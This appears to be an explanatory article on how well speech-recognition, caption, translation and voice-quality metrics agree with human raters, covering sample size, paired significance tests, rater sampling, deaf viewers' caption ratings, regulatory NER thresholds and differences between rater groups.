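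The original rule of counting ties as failures makes some sense when a developer has to choose between two transcripts of one sentence, because a tied metric doesn't help them choose. The rule is less suitable for comparing recognisers over thousands of sentences, where ties on single sentences matter little.

When two metrics favour opposite transcripts, exactly one of them matches the majority's choice, so their average agreement on such pairs is 50%, however well both do on other pairs. The more of these pairs a sample contains, the closer the two metrics' average agreement comes to 50%. The HATS percentages therefore do not estimate how often a metric would agree with readers on ordinary transcripts. If only 10% of pairs were tied and WER matched the majority on the rest as often as it does now, its agreement under the original rule would be 61% rather than 49%.

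Bañeras Roux and colleagues say that judging how representative HATS is would require analysing the errors each recogniser makes. Tholly, Wottawa and colleagues sort errors into four levels of severity in *A Benchmark of French ASR Systems Based on Error Severity*, and a similar classification could support that analysis.

*Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric* (Kim, Le and colleagues, 2021) reports an English study larger than HATS, in which annotators listened to the audio and could call two transcripts equally good. Over about 36,000 utterances, the correlation between their choices and the difference in metric scores was 0.39 for the best version of SemDist, 0.28 for WER and 0.13 for character error rate. SemDist's advantage over WER therefore held with different annotators, in another language and with audio, but WER did better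 than character error rate, the reverse of their order in HATS.

Bañeras Roux and colleagues suggest that the reversal may be due to their use of a written reference, or to the many silent letters in French spelling. The English study also took its transcripts from a single recogniser and measured correlation instead of agreement, so comparing the two studies does not show what caused the reversal. Telling these explanations apart would require an audio version of HATS, which its creators propose, and tests of character error rate in other languages.

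### When a sample flatters a metric

The choice of outputs can also make metrics look better than they are. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) found that in WMT's 2019 test of machine translation metrics, system-level correlations with human judgements were sometimes high mainly because one or two systems were far worse than the rest.

In an invented example, four systems have human scores of 70, 72, 74 and 76 and metric scores of 52, 50, 50 and 52, so the correlation is zero. Adding a very poor system, with a human score of 30 and a metric score of 20, raises the correlation to 0.99, although the metric is still useless for choosing among the four good systems.

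The English–German data contained 22 systems, two of them outliers. The table shows some of the correlations Mathur and colleagues calculated with and without the outliers. BLEU, the standard metric for many years, counts word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation. YiSi-2 compares the translation's meaning directly with the source text.

| Metric | All 22 systems | Without the two outliers |
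|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

Mathur and colleagues removed as outliers any systems whose human scores were more than 2.5 units from the median, where the unit was a robust measure of spread. They ignored metric scores when identifying outliers because an unusual combination of human and metric scores may be an error by the metric, which should stay in the data.

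Outliers can also make a metric look worse. On English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave a very poor system a high score, and removing that system raised the metric's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. The higher figure leaves out a serious error by the metric, so Mathur and colleagues caution against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

Both this study and HATS show that a metric's agreement with annotators also depends on the sample. Agreement can change by many points even when the annotators stay the same, so a difference between two studies is weak evidence that their annotators judge differently.

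### What 371 items can settle

SemDist's 90% comes from only 371 items. If these are a random sample from a larger collection of similar items, the standard error is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 371) ≈ 0.016,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 percentage points either way. The interval for WER's 63% is about 5 points either way. These gaps are too large for chance to explain, but smaller ones are not. The figures also moved when the dataset changed. On an earlier version with 900 items, Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues reported 88.8% for the best SemDist and 74.8% for character error rate, compared with 90% and 77% on the final version.

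The same paper proposes an error rate that counts the smallest number of corrections needed to bring SemDist below a threshold. With the threshold that agreed best with the HATS readers, the word-based version agreed with them on 67.9% of the unanimous items, compared with 62.5% for WER. This improvement is probably overstated, because the threshold was chosen using the same items.

The same issues affect the 2026 study of LLM judges. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues showed ten models the reference and both transcripts and asked them to explain their reasoning before choosing. The best results were as follows.

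| Judge or metric | Unanimous items | At least 70% agreement | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92% | 83% | 78% |
| SemDist, best version | 90% | 78% | 73% |

The confidence intervals on the unanimous items are roughly 92% to 96% for GPT-4.1 and 89% to 95% for the two judges that scored 92%. The overlap does not prove that the judges are equally good, because they judged the same items. If they find the same items difficult, much of the uncertainty is shared and cancels out when they are compared.

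McNemar's test, a paired test, compares two judges on the same items. Let b be the number of items on which only judge 1 agrees with the readers, and c the number on which only judge 2 does. Over n items, the difference in the judges' accuracy is (b − c)/n, because items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the judges were equally good, each of the remaining b + c items would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test gives the probability that a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then occur.

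On 371 items, 94% and 92% correspond to about 349 and 341 correct choices, so b − c is about 8. The percentages do not fix b and c themselves, and the conclusion depends on them:

| Only judge 1 right (b) | Only judge 2 right (c) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 22 | 0.33 |

In the top row, judge 1 is right wherever judge 2 is, and the difference between them is unlikely to be chance. In the bottom row, the judges share no errors, and a difference of this size could easily be chance. Bañeras-Roux and colleagues report only the percentages, without error bars or a paired test, so the ranking of the top judges is unsettled.

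The evidence that GPT-4.1 beats SemDist is firmer. On the full set, GPT-4.1 is right about 790 times and SemDist about 730 times. Even in the least favourable case, where they have no errors in common, GPT-4.1 alone would be right on about 270 items and SemDist alone on about 210, which gives a p-value of about 0.007. The advantage is therefore unlikely to be due to chance in which items were sampled.

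In the reconstructed votes, a reader's choice matches the majority of the other six on about 78% of all items, with half credit when those six are evenly split. GPT-4.1's 79% is therefore about what one more volunteer from the same pool would achieve. That is a strong result for an automatic judge, but it reflects agreement with this pool. The prompt may also have helped, because its worked example treats a grammatical error as more serious than an added "uh", while the human readers had to decide such questions for themselves.

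### Sampling items and sampling readers

The confidence intervals above reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of items. They treat the majority verdict on each item as fixed, but another seven readers might have reversed many of the four-to-three votes. Adding more items would not remove this uncertainty if the same few people judged them all.

A simple model for ratings separates the two sources of error. Suppose that each rating is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and random noise. If N items receive K ratings each, and R raters do equal shares of the work, the variance of the average rating is

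σ²_item/N + σ²_rater/R + σ²_noise/(NK).

If the standard deviations were 20 points for items, 10 for raters and 15 for noise (invented figures), 1,000 items judged by the same seven raters would give a standard error of 3.84 points. With 100,000 items it would still be 3.78, because the rater term would not change. Spreading the original 1,000 items over 143 raters would reduce it to about 1.1 points, with no more ratings in total. HATS benefits from such a spread, although its volunteers are not the random sample of the target population that the formula assumes.

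Researchers with a fixed budget must choose between collecting more items and collecting more judgements per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this choice to reviewing a restaurant. One could ask 1,000 people to try one meal each, or 20 people to try the same 50 meals.

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied the choice by simulation. They fitted statistical distributions to real datasets in which several people had labelled each item, for example for toxicity or offensiveness. They then generated human answers and the outputs of two models. Model A drew its answers from the same distribution as the humans, while model B's distribution had added noise. They asked how many human answers a test needs to detect that A is better.

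The best number of answers per item depended on the metric. For accuracy against the most common human answer, one or two per item usually worked best. On the distribution fitted to chatbot safety ratings, 1,000 answers were enough, with one per item. For a measure that compares the full spread of answers, 500 were enough, but with 80 per item. Pandita and colleagues explain that collecting more answers per item makes both models more likely to match the most common answer, which allows the worse model to catch up. *Forest vs Tree* reports an exception in a task with 12 possible answers, where accuracy worked best with 100 answers per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) similarly reports that as many as 100 answers per item can make results more reproducible on a fixed budget.

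The agreement rate in HATS is a form of accuracy against the most common answer. If the only aim were to rank metrics by it, it might have been better to collect the 7,150 choices on several thousand pairs, with one or two readers each. But the researchers would then have had little or no information about disagreement and no meaningful consensus subset. The simulations also leave out the need to represent the errors a recogniser makes. With 500 answers in total, collecting eighty per item would cover only about six items, far too few for that purpose. Pandita and colleagues did not test their recommendations by collecting new data.

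Their early simulations also treated the answers to different items as independent, although one person usually judges many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) relaxed this assumption by resampling real raters together with their answers across items. With 123 people who had all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations, the p-value for an accuracy comparison using 5,000 answers rose from 0.019 to 0.045. For toxicity ratings collected in batches of 20 comments, accounting for the batches raised the number of answers needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Each HATS reader judged 50 items, so the 7,150 choices likewise carry less information than if each had come from a different person.

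More readers from the same pool would make the majority verdict more stable, but a minority's preferences could still go undetected. Suppose a group with distinctive preferences makes up 10% of the HATS volunteers, or about 14 people. They would supply about 715 choices, fewer than one per item. If readers were assigned at random, 48% of the seven-person panels would have no members of the group, and only about 0.3% would have a majority from it. A metric could contradict the group on every item where the group and the majority differ, and still score 90% or more on the unanimous items.

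According to the French version of the paper by Bañeras Roux and colleagues, the volunteers reported their age, education, mother tongue and number of languages. The researchers describe the sample but do not compare the choices of different groups. With so few readers per item, comparing groups would require pooling many items, and it would not show the preferences of people whom the questionnaire did not identify, such as deaf viewers who rely on captions.

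## Metrics built for a particular audience: captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers

Researchers developed WER to measure transcript accuracy, not how well captions serve people who cannot hear the speech. In *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions*, Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017) proposed a metric for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers. Later studies compared its successor and another score, NER, with viewers' ratings of live television captions. Both followed the ratings fairly well for ordinary broadcast captions but much less well for captions produced by speech recognition. Designing a metric for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers therefore did not make it reliable for every kind of error.

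### How ACE weights an error

The Automated-Caption Evaluation (ACE) metric is based on a hypothesis, held by some literacy researchers, that many deaf adults understand a sentence by picking out its keywords. Eye-tracking research has also found that deaf readers look directly at only about 30% of the words in a text and tend to skip those they can predict. If so, an error does little harm when the word is predictable but may ruin the sentence when it isn't.

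When a caption shows e where the speaker said w, ACE gives the error an impact score:

I(e) = α E(w) + (1 − α) D(w, e).

E(w) measures how hard w is to guess from the surrounding words. A language model lists the 20 most likely words for that position, and ACE calculates the entropy of their probabilities, −Σ p log p, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Entropy is low when one word is much more likely than the rest, as in "The ___ was barking at the mail-man", and high when many words are plausible, as in "The meeting is scheduled on ___", where any weekday would fit.

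D(w, e) is the semantic distance between the two words, which ACE calculates from word embeddings. Replacing "requested" with "request" gives a small distance, and replacing "college" with "launch" gives a large one. For missing and added words, ACE uses the word's length instead.

Human judgements enter the metric through the weight α. In an earlier study, 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people aged 20 to 32 had answered questions about passages containing recognition errors. Kafle and Huenerfauth chose α = 0.65 because it best predicted those answers. With invented scores, for example, an error with E = 0.9 and D = 0.8 has an impact of 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.865, while one with E = 0.2 and D = 0.1 has an impact of 0.165.

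The score for a sentence of N words with n errors is

ACE = max I(e) / (log N − log n).

A higher ACE score means a worse caption. Since n/N is in effect the WER, the denominator equals log(1/WER), so the scores of two captions with the same WER can differ only because of their worst errors. Kafle and Huenerfauth give two faulty versions of a 20-word sentence, each with five errors. One changes "lead recruiter" to "relief worker" and "teams" to "chains", and the other drops five small words such as "on" and "to". Both have a WER of 25%, but the first has an ACE score of 0.65 and the second 0.28.

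To test the metric, Kafle and Huenerfauth recruited 22 deaf and 8 hard-of-hearing people in and around their university, with an average age of 23.5. Each participant saw 45 sentences from a staged business meeting, each with two faulty captions side by side, and rated every caption on a ten-level scale from "useless" to "useful". The two captions always had the same WER but different ACE scores. The one ACE favoured received a rating 2.5 points higher at the median. The strength of the rank correlation with the ratings was 0.74 for ACE and 0.11 for WER.

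This is good evidence that readers care about the differences ACE detects, but the comparison of correlations is biased against WER. Every caption had a WER between 25% and 30%, and such a narrow range limits how strongly WER could correlate with readers' judgements. Kafle and Huenerfauth also chose each pair for its contrast in ACE scores, much as HATS used pairs on which metrics disagreed. Participants could see the correct sentence, which caption users normally cannot. And because no hearing people took part, the experiment does not show that deaf readers weigh errors differently from hearing readers.

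A 2019 successor, ACE2, keeps the same two components but uses a neural language model to estimate how predictable a word is from more of its context.

### How human graders calculate NER

NER stands for number, edition and recognition. It is not an automatic metric, because trained people grade every error, but regulators use it in the same way, as a stand-in for viewers' judgements. Romero-Fresco and Martinez (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Live Subtitling*, give the formula as

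NER = 100 × (N − E − R) / N,

where N is the number of words, E is the total penalty for edition errors, and R is the total penalty for recognition errors. Edition errors arise when a captioner shortens or rephrases speech and loses information. Recognition errors are wrong words, whether the captioner or the software produced them. Each error has one of three grades.

| Grade | Penalty | Effect | Spoken words | Caption |
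|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.25 | the meaning is still clear | "Four people are still missing" | "For people are still missing" |
| Standard | 0.5 | the viewer loses information | "He's a valuable asset" | "He's a buy you a bull asset" |
| Serious | 1 | the caption is believable but false | "He never talks to Rudy" | "He never talks dirty" |

The grades reflect comments from viewers in a European research project. One said it is easy to work out the correct wording for many errors, adding "I'm deaf, not stupid". Another called some errors "lies".

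An NER score of 98 or more counts as good. In a 1,000-word programme this allows 20 penalty points, which could be 80 minor errors, 40 standard ones or 20 serious ones. Graders do not penalise a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. Leaving out a complete sentence normally adds 0.5 penalty points, however long it is, so skipping an 11-word sentence adds 11 errors to the WER calculation but only half a penalty point to the NER one.

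### Ratings of live television in 2024

*How Users Experience Closed Captions on Live Television* (Arroyo Chavez, Feanny and colleagues, 2024) reports a study by researchers at Gallaudet University, a university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students. They showed television clips to 54 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers and 17 hearing viewers. The 36 clips came from four programmes, and each appeared with its original live captions and with captions from two professional companies working from the recording. Captions either scrolled up line by line ("roll-up") or appeared in blocks ("pop-on"). The researchers removed the delay from the live captions. Viewers rated quality from 1 to 7.

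The table shows the correlations between the metrics and the average ratings of the live captions. The correlations are negative because higher scores on these metrics mean worse captions. Weighted WER weights each type of error according to how severe caption users considered it in an earlier survey.

| Metric | Pop-on captions | Roll-up captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Weighted WER | −0.41 | −0.52 |
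| ACE | −0.41 | −0.44 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.53 |

ACE2 did best in both styles, but the figures are imprecise. With 36 clips, the 95% confidence interval for the strength of the pop-on correlation is roughly 0.38 to 0.79 for ACE2 and 0.04 to 0.62 for WER. Each average rating came from only about eight viewers, and noise in the ratings weakens every correlation. Weighted WER correlated with plain WER at 0.96, so the survey weights hardly changed the ranking of the clips.

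Hearing viewers agreed with deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers that the live captions were worse than the professional ones, but saw a larger gap between the two kinds of captions when asked whether they had too many errors. Arroyo Chavez and colleagues suggest that people who can follow the speech notice errors more easily. The correlations pool both groups, so they cannot show whether ACE2 suits deaf viewers better than hearing ones.

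Even accurate captions did not receive perfect ratings. In a pilot with 22 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, professional captions averaged only 5.28 out of 7, and some viewers reported errors in every clip. Participants in the main study commented on captions that covered important parts of the picture or did not identify the speaker. None of the four metrics measures these problems.

### The same viewers, two kinds of error

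A larger study from Gallaudet tested whether the metrics work equally well for different captioning methods. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026), in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?*, recorded 70 clips of news, finance, sport, talk shows and competitions from live American television. They prepared each clip in four versions:

- the broadcast captions with their original delay, typically 7 to 12 seconds
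- the broadcast captions in sync with the sound
- speech-recognition captions with a delay of about 2 seconds
- speech-recognition captions in sync with the sound.

People probably produced most of the broadcast captions, though broadcasters do not disclose how they make them. AppTek, which supplies American broadcasters, generated the other captions. The 216 participants used captions regularly, and 13% of them were hearing. Each rated 16 clips, four per version, and 86 took the survey again with new clips, bringing the total to 4,832 ratings. The table covers the versions without delay.

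| Measure | Correlation with ratings, broadcast | Correlation with ratings, speech recognition | Average, broadcast | Average, speech recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.69 | −0.39 | 33.8% | 17.2% |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 | 95.3 | 94.3 |
| Viewers' rating (1 to 7) | – | – | 5.09 | 5.20 |

For broadcast captions, all three metrics correlated about equally well with the ratings, although NER takes by far the most labour. ACE2 no longer had its 2024 lead over WER. For speech-recognition captions, every correlation was much weaker. The share of the variation in ratings explained by a linear relationship with WER (the squared correlation) fell from 47% to 15%. A rough test that treats the two sets of captions as independent gives p-values of about 0.01 for the drops in correlation for WER and ACE2, and 0.03 for NER.

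The same people rated both sets of captions, so the audience cannot explain the change. The two sets contained different kinds of errors. Broadcast captions often left out whole stretches of speech. NER graders found that speech-recognition captions more often had missing speaker labels, wrong punctuation or misspelt names, such as "tick tock" for TikTok.

Part of the drop could have a purely statistical cause. The standard deviation of WER was 18.0 points for broadcast captions but only 12.7 for speech-recognition captions, and a narrower spread weakens a correlation even if the underlying relationship is the same. If r is the correlation in the first group and u is the second standard deviation divided by the first, the expected correlation in the second group is

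ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

If the narrower spread of scores were the only cause, the correlation would have a strength of 0.55 for WER and 0.52 for ACE2, but the observed strengths were 0.39 and 0.29. NER scores varied more for speech-recognition captions than for broadcast ones, so their correlation should have risen to about 0.70, but it fell to 0.38. The narrower spread therefore explains at most part of the drop for WER and ACE2, and none of it for NER.

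ACE2 did worst on speech-recognition captions, which is surprising because Kafle and Huenerfauth designed the original ACE for them. They tested it with single sentences and a recogniser they chose because it made many errors. The AppTek captions came from continuous television speech and contained fewer errors. Thompson and colleagues suggest that better language models might improve ACE2. They tested only one company's captions, so the correlations for other recognisers could differ.

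On average, viewers rated the two sets of captions in the table almost equally, but the broadcast captions had nearly twice the WER. The gap was widest for financial programmes, where WER averaged 44.6% for broadcast captions and 9.8% for speech recognition. The metrics therefore show differential item functioning between captioning methods: WER and, to a lesser extent, ACE2 favour speech recognition, while NER slightly favours the broadcast captions.

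### Delay and differences within the audience

None of these metrics takes delay into account, so a caption that arrives ten seconds late can still have a perfect score. Viewers care a great deal about delay. The average rating of broadcast captions fell from 5.09 to 3.66 when Thompson and colleagues restored the original delay. Two seconds of delay lowered the rating of speech-recognition captions from 5.20 to 4.81. Among the broadcast clips, longer delays were associated with larger drops in rating (r = −0.55). One participant found captions with mistakes "easier to follow than the captions that were delayed", unless a large part of the caption was missing.

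Hard-of-hearing viewers rated delayed broadcast captions about two points lower than synchronised ones, compared with 1.4 points for the whole sample. Deaf viewers minded delay less than either hard-of-hearing or hearing viewers, probably because people who listen while reading notice when the words and the sound do not match. Hard-of-hearing and hearing viewers also preferred speech-recognition captions somewhat more strongly than deaf viewers did. The three groups' average ratings did not differ significantly, so comparing only those averages would have missed these differences.

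Thompson and colleagues expected people under 35, who have grown up with automatic captions, to rate them more generously than older people do. Age had no significant effect on ratings overall, but younger viewers did prefer speech recognition more than older viewers did when captions were in sync. This difference was smaller when captions were delayed. Individual ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 to 2 points on the seven-point scale for many clips.

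The sample overrepresented some groups. About 58% of participants identified as deaf and 17% as hard of hearing, 72% used American Sign Language, and 77% had at least a bachelor's degree. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that hard-of-hearing people and non-signers were underrepresented. Since hard-of-hearing viewers were the most sensitive to delay in broadcast captions, a more representative group of participants would probably have penalised delay more.

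Better samples are hard to get. *Understanding User Responses to Live Closed Captioning in Canada* (Roots, 2024) describes a survey that aimed for 200 people in each of four groups: deaf, deafened, hard of hearing and hearing. Very few people called themselves deafened, so the organisers merged them with the deaf group. Ordinary survey panels reached too few deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and most recruitment went through advocacy organisations. The final sample included 157 deaf, 173 hard-of-hearing and 220 hearing people.

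Neither Gallaudet study reports separate correlations for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers, so it is unknown whether a metric correlates equally well with both groups' ratings. The individual ratings from 2026 are public, but Thompson and colleagues restrict access to the demographic data because participants from such a small community might be identifiable. Outside researchers must request access to compare the groups.

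### Why a pass mark of 98 matters

Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, has made a minimum NER score a legal requirement. Its earlier standard, from 2012, required live English captions to match 95% of the spoken words. In 2014, broadcasters reported that the standard was unachievable and that every English-language broadcaster was in breach. The CRTC suspended the rule in 2016 while a working group of broadcasters, captioning companies and deaf and hard-of-hearing organisations tested NER. In *English-language closed captioning mandatory quality standards relating to the accuracy rate* (CRTC, 2019), it replaced the old rule with a minimum NER score of 98, binding from March 2020. Live French captions have a separate accuracy target of 85%, according to the CRTC's *TV Access for People who are Deaf or Hard of Hearing*.

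The British regulator Ofcom has used NER to assess live subtitles, and official subtitling guidelines in Spain and Brazil include it. The United States has no numerical standard for caption quality, although advocates have proposed NER there.

Much of the Canadian debate was about consistency. Evaluators with only three hours of training scored captions inconsistently, so the CRTC now requires certified evaluators. Certification makes the scores more repeatable, but it does not show that viewers would agree with them. The Canadian survey asked people about clips with different NER scores, yet Thompson and colleagues describe their 2026 study as the first explicit comparison of NER with viewers' ratings.

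A pass mark works only if the scores are at the right level as well as in the right order. In the 2026 study, only 11 of the 70 broadcast captions and 4 of the 70 speech-recognition captions reached the pass mark of 98, although viewers gave both sets an average of just over 5 out of 7 when the captions were in sync. The average NER scores of the two sets differed by about one point, which is half of what a caption can lose before it fails.

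The result can also depend on a single type of error. *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English* (Romero-Fresco and Fresno, 2023) describes a 2018 test in which two speech recognisers captioned eight British television clips. The automatic captions averaged 95.7, and none reached the pass mark of 98. Without punctuation errors, most of which were minor, the average rose to 97.3 and two of the 16 sets passed. Human captions of the same clips averaged 97.0, so counting punctuation errors also affected whether people or machines appeared more accurate.

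Error definitions also vary between countries. Canada's working group changed them to make scoring more consistent, and the American evaluators in the 2026 study followed guidelines written for stenographers in 2008. The CRTC nevertheless kept the 98 threshold, saying it was the international standard. In a 2026 decision on streaming services, it set no fixed standard for live captions and chose to monitor their quality instead, according to a legal summary on Mondaq.

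## How far groups of raters differ: listening tests, text ratings and preference surveys

Studies that compare groups of raters tend to find that the groups agree closely about which synthetic voices sound best, but agree less about whether a comment is offensive or a chatbot's answer is safe. The apparent size of a gap also depends on how researchers report it, because the same difference can look large as a change of rank and small as a correlation.

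### English-speaking and Japanese listeners

Singing voice conversion changes who seems to be singing in a recording but keeps the words and tune. *The Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2023* (Huang, Violeta and colleagues, 2023) compared 25 systems that learned the target voice from songs and 24 that learned it from speech alone. Two companies recruited 40 English-speaking listeners, most with American accents, and 319 Japanese listeners. The listeners rated how natural each clip sounded, from 1 to 5, and judged on a four-point scale whether the singer was the same as in a genuine recording.

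| Systems learned the voice from | Rating | Correlation between the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| songs | naturalness | 0.985 |
| songs | similarity to the singer | 0.975 |
| speech | naturalness | 0.985 |
| speech | similarity to the singer | 0.924 |

The groups ranked the systems in nearly the same order but used the scales differently. Japanese listeners tended to give higher scores for naturalness, and English-speaking listeners for similarity. Japanese listeners gave three of the systems trained on songs a higher average naturalness score than the genuine recordings, whereas English-speaking listeners gave no system a higher average. A metric fitted to the Japanese scores could therefore rank most systems correctly for both groups but rate some as more natural than genuine singing when English-speaking listeners would not.

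The groups also chose different winners among the systems trained on speech, for both naturalness and similarity, although their scores were highly correlated (0.985 and 0.924). If two sets of scores have a correlation of r, predicting one from the other leaves errors with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²) times that of the scores, or 17% for r = 0.985. If the systems' averages had a standard deviation of 0.8 points (an invented figure), the typical error would be about 0.14 points, enough to swap two leading systems. Some of these errors are sampling noise, so the different winners are only weak evidence of different tastes.

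For the systems trained on speech, pitch error, an automatic measure, had a rank correlation of −0.67 with the Japanese similarity scores but only −0.22 with the English ones. This difference is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.924 between the groups. If all three figures were the same kind of correlation, the English one would have to be at least 0.33 in magnitude. But the 0.924 is a linear correlation, so a few very poor systems may have raised it, as outliers did in the translation data that Mathur and colleagues examined. The groups may therefore agree less about the order of the better systems than the table suggests.

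### Familiar accents and unfamiliar languages

*CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026) tested whether listeners favour their own accent. The 4,000 clips were either recordings of 32 speakers with ten English accents or the output of 24 systems that compressed and rebuilt those recordings or imitated the speakers' voices. Of the 25 listeners, 19 had American accents, three English, two Canadian and one Scottish. Each rated 784 clips from 1 to 5.

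| Rating | Clips | Listener shares the speaker's accent | Listener has another accent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | all | 3.62 | 3.49 | < 0.001 |
| Similarity to the speaker | all | 4.12 | 4.00 | < 0.001 |
| Similarity of accent | all | 4.24 | 3.96 | < 0.001 |
| Naturalness | genuine recordings only | 4.15 | 4.03 | 0.16 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that listeners judge the naturalness of real speech much the same whatever their accent. They suggest that the naturalness gap across all clips arises because developers train most systems on American English. However, the gap is almost the same for the genuine recordings (0.12 points) as for all clips (0.13 points). The genuine recordings have too few ratings to establish a gap of that size.

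It is also unclear whether the gap is a preference for one's own accent. If the ten accents were equally common, about three-quarters of the same-accent ratings would come from Americans judging American speakers. Those ratings would be higher even without favouritism if the systems were better at American speech. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to test whether Americans prefer American speech to English speech by a wider margin than English listeners do, and three English listeners are too few for that. If individual listeners' strictness had a standard deviation of 0.5 points (again invented), the difference between the averages of 19 American and three English listeners would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.6 points, several times the gap in the table. There is only one Scottish listener, so researchers cannot tell whether that person's ratings are typical of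 Scottish listeners.

The study also reports how similarly the groups ranked the systems. For naturalness, the average rank correlation between groups ranged from 0.52 for clips of Welsh speakers to 0.90 for clips of South African speakers. But these averages include only statistically significant correlations. With 25 sets of clips to rank, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so pairs of groups that agreed less than this were left out. This is partly why the reported agreement exceeded 0.4 for every accent. On the other hand, the only Scottish listener heard just three or so clips per system for each accent. Ratings averaged over so few clips are noisy, which would lower the correlations even if all the listeners had the same taste.

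Listeners who do not know the language at all might differ more. International standards for testing noise suppression, the software that removes background noise from calls, require raters to be native speakers of the language, although many people take calls in a second language. In *Effect of Language Proficiency on Subjective Evaluation of Noise Suppression Algorithms*, Naderi, Mittag and colleagues (2020) had Americans and Germans rate recordings in English, German and Mandarin. The researchers processed the recordings in 12 ways, adding car noise, distorting the speech as noise suppression does, or both. Each group gave each version more than 60 valid ratings.

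Within each group, average scores for the native language correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those for the other languages. Conclusions about which kinds of processing differed in quality were less consistent. The 12 kinds of processing form 66 pairs, and each pair was tested for a significant difference in speech quality. Among German listeners, the result for English recordings differed from the result for German ones in eight pairs (12%), and the result for Mandarin recordings differed in five (8%). In each of these pairs, the difference was significant in one language but not the other, which is a milder disagreement than preferring opposite versions. Some of these disagreements would probably occur even if the same people repeated the test in German.

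When American and German ratings of the same recordings differed significantly, the native speakers usually gave the higher score. Language had no significant effect on how German listeners rated the background noise, which is plausible because people can judge noise without understanding the speech. Naderi and colleagues did not test the listeners' language skills, and the two groups came from different crowdsourcing platforms, so nationality and recruitment may also have contributed to the differences. They recommend recruiting a representative sample of the service's users. For a call service with many second-language users, this would mean departing from the native-speaker rule.

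### Offensive comments and polite emails

Many of the best-known findings about rater groups come from text ratings. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023) introduced POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, supplied samples matching the American population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people each rated 50 Reddit comments from "not offensive at all" (1) to "very offensive" (5). In another, 506 people each rated the politeness of 50 emails. Many of the emails came from the archives of the energy company Enron, and the rest were politer versions written by other participants.

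Pei and Jurgens estimated how much each group's ratings differed on average from a reference group's, holding constant the comment or email and the raters' other traits. The table shows some of their results. The z-value is the difference divided by its standard error, and a value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The last column is not from the paper.

| Task | Comparison | Difference (points) | z, published | z, allowing for repeated raters (own calculation) |
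|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | women and men | −0.02 | −1.1 | −0.4 |
| Offensiveness | Black and Asian | +0.18 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Offensiveness | Hispanic and Asian | −0.41 | −5.2 | −2.1 |
| Offensiveness | aged 60–64 and 18–25 | +0.31 | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| Politeness | women and men | −0.04 | −3.1 | −1.3 |
| Politeness | Black and Asian | +0.19 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Politeness | aged 60–64 and 18–25 | +0.25 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
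| Politeness | college and high school | −0.15 | −9.4 | −3.9 |

The correction is needed because the published model accounts for differences between items but not for lasting differences between individual raters. As with the HATS choices, 50 ratings from one person carry less information than 50 from different people. When each rater supplies m ratings, the variance of a group difference grows by a factor of about

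1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the remaining variation that comes from lasting differences between raters. With m = 50 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the standard errors are about 2.4 times as large. The true ρ may be higher or lower. On this assumption, the effects of age and education on politeness remain clear, but several of the racial differences become uncertain.

Black participants gave higher scores than Asian participants for both the offensiveness of comments and the politeness of emails, and people aged 60 to 64 did the same relative to the youngest adults. These groups may have found the comments ruder and the emails more courteous, or they may tend to choose higher numbers on any scale. Different people did the two tasks, so the data cannot show whether the same individuals scored high on both. If the pattern is only a habit of scoring high, it would affect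 which items reach a pass mark but not how they rank.

Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the original offensiveness scores for the same comments. The correlation was 0.66 for the average rating by White annotators and about 0.4 for the averages by Black and Asian annotators. They suggest that the original scores largely reflect the views of White people. However, the number of ratings may explain the difference by itself. Each comment had 8.7 ratings on average, and in a sample that matches the American population, about six would come from White annotators and one from a Black annotator. An average of k ratings has a reliability of

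kR / (1 + (k − 1)R),

where R is the reliability of a single rating. Correlations with any other measure shrink with the square root of reliability. The raters' agreement in POPQUORN suggests an R of about 0.29, which gives reliabilities of 0.71 for six ratings and 0.29 for one. If Black annotators had exactly the same opinions as White ones, the expected correlation would therefore be 0.66 × √(0.29/0.71), or about 0.42. The published gap is close to what smaller numbers alone would produce, so it is poor evidence that the original scores favour one group's views.

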